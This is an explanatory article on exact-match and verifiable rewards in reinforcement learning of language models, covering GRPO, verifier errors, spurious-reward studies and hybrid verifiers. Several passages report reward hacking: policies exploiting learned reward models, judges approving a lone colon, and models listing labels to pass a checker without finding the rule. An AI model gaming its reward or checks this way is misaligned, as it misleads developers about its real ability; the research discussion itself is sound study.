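# Why exact-match rewards work for short answers but fail for free-form text in reinforcement learning of language models

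## What is an exact-match reward, and how does it train a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict a large body of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a separate procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-reward ones more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call each response sampled during training a rollout.

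Where a problem has a known solution, such as a number or a short formula, the reward can come from a simple comparison. The training data hold the solution as a reference answer, and a program finds the final answer in each rollout and checks it against the stored one. An exact-match reward is 1 if the two agree, usually after some tidying of notation, and 0 if they do not. For a prompt $x$, a rollout $y$ and a reference answer $a^*$:

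$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) = a^*]$$

Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the answer that the program extracts from the rollout, and it is the only part of the rollout that affects the reward. The bracketed expression equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

A verifier is anything that determines whether a rollout is correct. A rule-based verifier is a program like the one just described, while a model-based verifier is a second language model. Training with rewards from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

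### One problem through the loop

Suppose a school problem is to find how many bottles are left when a warehouse holds 48 crates of 30 bottles each and 190 bottles break. The reference answer is 1250. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. The box is there only so that a program can find the answer easily.

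The policy writes eight rollouts for this prompt. They differ because the policy draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Each rollout starts with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and should end with the answer in a box. The verifier takes the contents of the last box and normalises them, which here means deleting spaces and the commas that separate thousands. It then compares the result with 1250.

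| Rollout | Reasoning | Boxed answer | Normalised | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies, then subtracts | 1250 | 1250 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Multiplies, then subtracts | 1,250 | 1250 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Makes two slips that cancel out | 1250 | 1250 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Forgets the broken bottles | 1440 | 1440 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | Adds 190 instead of subtracting | 1630 | 1630 | 0 | −0.77 |
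| 6 | Multiplies 48 by 3 | −46 | −46 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | Subtracts wrongly | 1,350 | 1350 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | Reaches the length limit | none | none | 0 | −0.77 |

The chain of thought in Rollout 3 gives 48 × 30 as 1,430 and then 1,430 − 190 as 1,250. Both steps are wrong, but the final answer is right, so the rollout earns the same reward as the two sound solutions.

### From rewards to an update

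The last column of the table comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than the others for the same prompt. With $G$ rollouts in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

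Three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation of a set of zeros and ones with mean $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ 1.29, and an incorrect one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Some code divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to about 1.21 and −0.72. The eight advantages add up to zero.

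The rarer an outcome is within the group, the larger its advantage in absolute value. If only one rollout in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65 and that of each failure −0.38. With seven correct out of eight, each success would get 0.38 and the single failure −2.65. The absolute size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the eight advantages above would be exactly the same with those rewards.

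The algorithm then gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over many prompts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. At the start of an update the two probabilities are equal, so $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1. The gradient for each token is then $A_i$ times the gradient of that token's log probability, with a weight for the rollout's length. The update therefore makes the tokens of rollouts 1 to 3 more probable, including the slips in rollout 3, and the tokens of rollouts 4 to 8 less probable.

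The other parts of the formula limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much in one update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that *DAPO* gives as the usual default, there is no further gain from raising a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012. The last term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The *DAPO* system omits this term, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

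GRPO compares rollouts with one another mainly to save memory and computation. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the policy's expected reward with a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. However, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

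### Why a uniform group teaches nothing

Suppose all eight rollouts had reached 1250. Every reward would be 1 and so would the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as the notation in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) indicates. All eight advantages would therefore be zero. The same happens if all eight rollouts are wrong. In either case the reward contributes no gradient, and only the Kullback–Leibler penalty, if the developer has kept it, still affects the weights.

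Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, and which therefore carry no signal, are common in practice. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains no correct answer with probability $(1-p)^G$. A group of sixteen has no correct answer 44% of the time if the policy solves the problem one time in twenty, and 85% of the time if it solves it one time in a hundred. Exact-match training can therefore only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally. Groups can also be all correct. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with all rollouts correct grew steadily during training, so fewer prompts in each batch carried any signal.

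Their remedy was to discard uniform groups and keep sampling new prompts until the batch is full. When they added this step to a run that already included their other changes, the score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain in their table, but they added the changes one after another, and the order may affect the size of each gain. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards most of the hard problems and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still uses the same basic setup in its experiments, with 16 rollouts per prompt and the same 17,000 mathematics problems, but it increases the advantage of correct rollouts on hard prompts.

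### What counts as a match

The equals sign in the reward formula can be implemented in several ways. The most literal is to compare two strings character by character, perhaps after removing spaces. This is fast, and it is adequate when the answer is a whole number that people write in only one or two ways. But it wrongly rejects a rollout that ends in 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.

A symbolic verifier compares mathematical objects instead. Math-Verify, a widely used example from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, extracts the answer from the text, converts it into an expression in SymPy (a Python library for algebra), and tests whether that expression is equivalent to the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists pairs that the company's previous checker had wrongly treated as different: 1/3 and 0.333333; "k = 1" and "1"; {1} ∪ {1,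 4} and {1, 4}. The old checker could also fail at extraction, before any comparison. It expected models to introduce the answer with one fixed sentence, and it found no answer in a response that ended with a boxed 5 followed by the word "cars".

The mathematics reward in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, tests symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares plain strings, so the same training script can give different rewards on two computers. Research papers also use the term "exact match" loosely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for training chat models, lists "exact match against extracted answer" as the check for two sets of mathematics problems. For one set, its program takes the last number in the response, and for the other it applies a more lenient matching procedure.

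Code needs a different kind of rule, because two correct programs may share almost no lines. The usual verifier runs the program on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, as programmers do with unit tests. DeepSeek used such test cases for the competition programming problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The comparison is still exact, but it applies to what the program does rather than how it is written. Lambert and colleagues also wrote small programs that check whether a response satisfies a constraint stated in the prompt, which likewise requires no reference text.

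### How a verifier errs

A verifier can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives typical examples of false negatives: 0.5π when the reference answer is 90°, and "3 hours" when it is "180 minutes". False positives usually come from extracting the wrong part of a response. If the verifier takes the last number as the answer, a rollout that ends "the answer is 1440, not 1250" earns a reward for the bottle problem, where 1250 is correct. With code, a faulty program passes when none of the prepared inputs triggers the fault.

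Imagine a verifier that checks 100 rollouts, 40 of which have the correct answer:

| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 35 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Answer is wrong | 1 false positive | 59 true negatives |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 35 out of 36, or about 97%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. Both depend only on the final answer, so rollout 3 in the bottle problem counts as a true positive despite its faulty arithmetic.

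A more lenient matching rule tends to raise recall but can lower precision. For example, accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is sensible in most problems but wrong in one that asks for an exact fraction. Rule-based verifiers mostly err on the strict side. The three common ones that Huang and colleagues tested had precision above 99% but noticeably lower recall.

### Rules and reward models

Before RLVR became common, the standard way to refine a chat model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its score as the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the RLHF and RLVR objectives side by side, and they differ mainly in the reward term. RLHF uses the reward model's score for the whole response and needs no reference answer. RLVR uses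 $\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)]$, which depends only on the final answer and requires a reference answer for every prompt. A reward model can therefore score a letter of condolence, which an exact-match rule cannot usefully do. But its score is a learned estimate of quality, and a policy can find responses that raise the score without being better.

GRPO works with either learned or verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a trained reward model, while Lambert and colleagues used PPO with verifiable rewards.

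Lambert and colleagues, in a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, named RLVR in November 2024. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a verified response and 0 otherwise, and trained on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. They presented the method as new, but described it as a simplified form of earlier work on bootstrapping reasoning and acknowledged that others had already used answer matching to improve mathematical performance alone. Their model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. In a separate test on GSM8K, the verifiable reward alone did better than the verifiable reward combined with a reward model's score.

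*DeepSeek-R1* reported in January 2025 that training with the same signal produced a large gain in accuracy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the reward was the sum of a rule-based accuracy score and a score for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

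DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the measured reward rises while the quality it should track does not. It added that retraining such models takes substantial computation and complicates training. DeepSeek based this on experience and reported no side-by-side test on mathematics in the passage. But it used reward models again for general requests when training the final R1 model. It added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

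## Why does the check work when the answer is short?

An exact-match reward suits the bottle problem because 1250 is the only correct answer, so the program can compare every answer with one stored value. People write that value in only a few ways, such as 1250, 1,250 and 1250.0, and a programmer can foresee them and write a normalisation rule for each. Longer answers can be written in more ways, and Huang and colleagues warn that rules miss correct answers especially when the answers are long. The box also helps because the program always looks for the answer in the same place. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

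A wrong answer also rarely matches the reference by chance, because there are many possible wrong answers. One training method that Gupta and Joshi review uses the most common answer among the policy's own rollouts in place of a reference answer. At the start of training, only 37% of these majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong rollouts gave a different answer, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

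The policy must also succeed now and then, since a group of failures carries no signal. A numerical answer doesn't guarantee this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated arithmetic problems with answers such as 8586.00036544592. A 1-or-0 reward rarely paid out on these and made training unstable, so they used a reward that falls gradually with the distance between the model's answer $a$ and the reference $b$:

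$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that misses 8586.00036544592 by 0.1 scores about 0.95 under this formula and 0 under exact match.

### Why the program is hard to deceive

Because only the boxed answer counts, a confident tone, a long explanation or a claim to have double-checked the result has no effect on the reward. To earn a reward for a wrong answer, the policy would have to produce, without seeing the reference, a string that the normalisation rules turn into the reference even though its value differs. Rule-based verifiers therefore have near-perfect precision. An LLM judge takes the whole response as input, which gives the policy many more ways to earn a reward for a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single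 colon.

Rules can still contain loopholes. One checker in the same survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. This false positive occurs every time, but it gives the policy little to exploit, because a rollout has to come within one of the right value to benefit.

### How grading the end selects the reasoning

Because the update reinforces every token of a rewarded rollout, exact match improves reasoning only if sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Suppose a share $s$ of rollouts reason soundly and reach the right answer with probability $q_S$, while the rest do so with probability $q_F$. Among the rewarded rollouts, the share with sound reasoning is

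$$\frac{s\,q_S}{s\,q_S + (1-s)\,q_F}$$

If $q_F$ is close to zero, almost every reward goes to sound reasoning, even though no program checks the reasoning. $q_F$ depends heavily on the number of possible answers. In the table, we assume that 20% of rollouts reason soundly, that 90% of those end correctly, and that the other 80% of rollouts pick an answer at random.

| Type of answer | Chance that one guess is right | Chance of at least one lucky hit in eight guesses | Share of rewarded rollouts with sound reasoning |
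|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 99.6% | 31% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | 47% |
| Three-digit integer (100 to 999) | 0.11% | 0.9% | 99.5% |

The chance that at least one of eight blind guesses is correct is $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$ for the four-option question and $1 - (899/900)^8 \approx 0.009$ for the three-digit integer. The difference matters most for problems that the policy cannot solve. With three-digit answers, all eight guesses are nearly always wrong, and the group produces no update. With four options, about nine groups in ten contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO assigns large advantages that reflect only luck. These errors have no consistent direction, and over many prompts sound reasoning still earns more reward than guessing, because it is right 90% of the time rather than 25%. But the signal is weaker and noisier than the same number of rewards would give on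 an open numerical question.

Real guesses aren't uniform. A policy that has learned that contest answers tend to be small whole numbers will guess correctly more often than one time in 900. When Wu and colleagues tested a Llama model on AIME 2025, the only problem it got right was an accident of this sort, reached through faulty reasoning.

Two errors can cancel out, as in rollout 3 of the bottle problem, but this is about as rare as a lucky guess. An unsound method that regularly gives the right value is a bigger problem. For example, a policy might work out the first three cases of a counting problem, extend the pattern without justification, and be right most of the time. Exact match then reinforces the habit whenever the answer is right, a problem that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls pathway corruption. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right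 answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer wanted the reward to reflect valid reasoning.

On some tasks, taking a shortcut is easier than reasoning. In an inductive-logic benchmark that the same survey describes, the model should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels it predicts. Policies trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Although the labels were short and the comparison was exact, a model could pass the check without the right reasoning.

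### Rewards that carry no information

If exact match works by selecting good reasoning, a reward unrelated to correctness should teach the policy nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on the same problems under different rules for assigning rewards of one or zero. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, before training, and they tested it again after 300 steps.

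| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

Incorrect labels may carry some information, since many are close to the true value and a rollout has to produce an answer that the program can extract, but random rewards carry none. Advantages are relative to the group, so if most rewarded rollouts are correct, most penalised ones are too. The high share of correct answers among rewarded rollouts therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help. The probability of a reward hardly mattered. Values from 0.001 to 0.7 all eventually brought gains of 15 to 20 points, and only a probability of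 zero, which gives every rollout in a group the same reward, brought no gain.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and spurious rewards did not improve Meta's Llama models or made them worse. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct-answer rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

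Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, although it could not run any. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with each of the spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues then made each response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

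### Where the gains came from

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues hypothesised that GRPO's clipping makes random rewards, which should otherwise favour no habit, favour those the model already has. The February 2026 revision presents this as the explanation. Wu and colleagues give an example with the usual clipping limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, and because no probability can exceed 1, clipping never restricts its increase. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Random increases and decreases therefore do not cancel exactly, and tokens that were already very likely tend to become more likely.

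Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping could still matter despite that ratio, because the unclipped part is noise that averages out over hundreds of steps, while even a small bias accumulates. Their training runs are stronger evidence, since accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, whereas Shao and colleagues had found steady gains only with clipping. But Shao and colleagues also saw accuracy rise or fall without clipping depending on the random seed, so a handful of runs on either side may be weak evidence.

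Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test set, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. Its training data was evidently contaminated with many of the MATH-500 problems, so random rewards may simply have made the model recall their answers more reliably.

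To test this, they trained the same model on their newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. This is good evidence that spurious rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory accounts for the whole gain on MATH-500, because the experiment also changed the type of problem and replaced the binary reward with a graded one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that a model applying a familiar arithmetic procedure to a new problem is generalising, however many similar problems it has seen.

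Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal activations from the model trained on spurious rewards into the original model, layer by layer, and located the retrieval of stored answers in layers 18 to 20. Scaling particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on contaminated data. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation, but Llama and OLMo did not. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this smaller gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

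Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. In a run without clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. The effect therefore isn't confined to Qwen. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain, although it too may have seen the test problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which makes it a poor case for ruling out contamination.

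Their theory also explains less than they claim, because it can account for smoother training in strong models but not for a rise in accuracy. They measure the advantage that correct rollouts lose when rewards are random, and find that with $n_c$ correct rollouts in a group of $G$ the expected loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This is also the total advantage that correct rollouts would have received from a perfect verifier. On average, random rewards therefore remove the whole signal at every level of ability, and a strong model loses less only because its signal was smaller to begin with.

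Part of the gain may not be learning in any useful sense. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better before training without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such comparisons more generally, arguing that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original with a good prompt.

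Gupta and Joshi list the mechanism as one of the field's open disagreements. Prompt format, existing habits and memorised answers probably all contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the test. A rise in score under RLVR doesn't by itself prove that the reward carried information. The reward curve during training is no more reliable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy received 149% more reward on wrong labels generated by a model than on clean ones, but its accuracy suffered.

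This affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running spurious rewards as a control. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so 7.7 points of the gain depended on the verifier being right.

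## How often does the check reject correct short answers?

Rule-based verifiers reject a noticeable share of correct answers even when every answer fits on one line. Huang and colleagues measured that share on four sets of mathematics problems used for RLVR: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They drew 1,000 problems from each set and collected 8,000 responses from both models that write short solutions and models that write long chains of thought. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, compare each answer with the reference, and scored the rules against its verdicts.

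To check GPT-4o, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, 200 of them from a science dataset. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.93 overall and 0.91 at its lowest. Agreement was close, but GPT-4o may still have labelled a few wrong answers as correct. If a rule rejected one of those answers, the rejection would be wrongly counted as a mistake.

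### Recall in mathematics and science

The table gives the recall of three common verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. The science problems come from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Verifier | Method | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
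| VERL | Mostly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Parses the formula | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | Parses the formula | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was 0.99 or higher on all four mathematics sets and at least 0.98 in science, so almost all the errors were rejections of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues report two averages for recall in mathematics, 86% and 0.92. The 86% is the mean for the VERL string matcher in the table, and the 0.92 is the mean for the Hugging Face verifier over two models that write long chains of thought. Their headline claim that rules misjudge 14% of correct responses therefore describes the string matcher, the crudest of the three programs. The two that parse formulas reject about 7 or 8% of correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, the string matcher's recall is 0.78, and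 parsing recovers nearly half of the correct answers it misses. In science, however, the Hugging Face verifier rejects more than half of the correct answers, even though it parses formulas.

Recall was also lower for the long-reasoning models than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to be harder to compare. If the rule rejects every answer to such a problem, it makes a mistake only when the model solves it. A verifier's recall may therefore be lower by the end of training than when a developer tested it on the starting policy, even though its code has not changed.

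### From whole numbers to phrases

Whole numbers are the easiest answers to compare. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of problems from South Korea's university entrance examination, compares a rule with an LLM judge on 227 problems that have integer answers. Where the rule could extract an answer, it agreed with the judge 99.31% of the time and rejected an answer that the judge accepted in only 0.5% of cases. But the rule found no final answer in about a quarter of the 95,072 responses. Some of those responses may not have contained one, but extracting integer answers is clearly a larger problem than comparing them.

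Correct answers are rejected more often when they can be fractions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 of 500 responses to MATH problems and wrongly accepted none. That is 10.4% of all responses and a larger share of the correct ones. On the same problems, an LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

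The table shows how the comparison gets harder as answers become less like plain numbers. It draws on the same paper, Huang and colleagues, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of answer | Reference | Equivalent answer | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 448/15625 | 0.028672 | Numerical evaluation |
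| Angle | π/4 | 45° | Unit conversion, and a question that asks for an angle |
| Expression | $C_n^4$ | $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ | The definition of the notation |
| Range | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | A translation between two notations |
| Formula with text | "The generating function is" and a product over $n$ | The same product over $m$ | Skipping the words and renaming the variable |
| Phrase | Any odd number of participants | odd | An understanding of English and of the question |

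A programmer can make the check accept the fraction with one line of code. The angle is harder because whether the two answers are equivalent depends on the question, which most rule-based verifiers don't take as input. No general rule exists for the phrase, and a program that accepted any answer sharing a word with the reference would also accept "any odd number of rounds".

*General-Reasoner* (2025) found a similar pattern across subjects. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%, while a small model trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%. The rule did worst on lists and strings of text. It also failed on some multiple-choice questions because the policy wrote out the chosen option instead of giving its letter. The 22.2% is far below the 47% that Huang and colleagues measured for the Hugging Face verifier in science.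 The two tests used different samples and judges, so neither figure is a general recall rate for the software.

Parsing does not solve every formatting problem either. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection is an error. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, with a simple string normaliser accepting the most. Two configurations of Math-Verify gave different results on 49.9% of them. The normaliser rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots, compared with 0.2% for Math-Verify in its default LaTeX configuration. But Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, such as adding a full stop, while the normaliser rejected 4.4%.

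Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the default configuration's failures. This figure depends partly on the test, because about half of the rewrites for that configuration changed spaces or punctuation, and models don't make such changes at the same rate. The acceptance rates are therefore not estimates of recall in training, but they do show that a developer can lose correct answers through settings that papers rarely report. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a check that uses Math-Verify's parser to turn the model's answer into a string and accepts the answer if that string matches the reference exactly. If it doesn't, the check runs Math-Verify's equivalence test. The developers found it crucial to put the reference answer in a box for this test, because parsing it directly could alter the expression.

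### How many rejections are wrong?

Recall measures the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, but developers also need to know how often a reward of 0 is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this on Big-Math-RL-Verified, a set of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each problem four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses with a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed the rejections. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as a false negative only if both models judged the answer correct, which they did for 87,000 responses, or 38.5% of the rejections. The researchers checked 200 of these false negatives by hand and found one mistake.

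The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as more than 38% of model-generated responses. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so the false negatives were roughly 9% of the total. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted every response outside the 226,000, its recall was 774,000 out of 861,000, or about 0.90. The true value is probably somewhat lower, since some of the other responses had no boxed answer. The result is therefore consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

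The two measures differ because the share of wrong rejections depends on the policy. With accuracy $p$, recall $R$ and no false positives, the share of rejected responses that are in fact correct is

$$\frac{p(1-R)}{1-pR}$$

A reward of 0 becomes less reliable as the policy improves, even if recall stays constant. At a recall of 0.90, about 6% of rejections are wrong when the policy solves 40% of the problems, 38% when it solves 86%, and 66% when it solves 95%.

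Xu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the wrong rejections by cause. The most common cause was natural language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as intervals and inequalities. In one source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong. Some of their categories are open to dispute because they include rounded answers, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. Whether a rounded answer is correct depends on the precision the question asks for.

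False negatives also tend to affect several rollouts for the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, on a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. They note that prompt difficulty may explain part of this correlation. One unusual reference answer can make a verifier reject every correct rollout in a group, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

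Xu and colleagues observed this loss during training. Early in a run, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. The difference is the 15% of prompts that the policy had solved at least once but that contributed no update. Over the whole run, false negatives averaged 20% of rollouts. That figure is probably higher than it would be on an unselected set, because the experiment used problems with low pass rates, and a verifier that rejects correct answers can itself cause a low pass rate.

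### A rule first, then a model

When a rule accepts an answer, it is nearly always right, but many of its rejections are wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier that applies the rule first and consults a language model only about the answers the rule rejects. They used Hugging Face's rule and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training for the task. On the static mathematics data, the hybrid raised mean recall from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered mean precision from above 0.99 to 0.98. Precision fell most on Skywork-OR1, from 0.988 to 0.954. The model would have been a poor replacement for the rule, since its mean recall on its own was only 0.76. Huang and colleagues say that small models can overthink simple comparisons.

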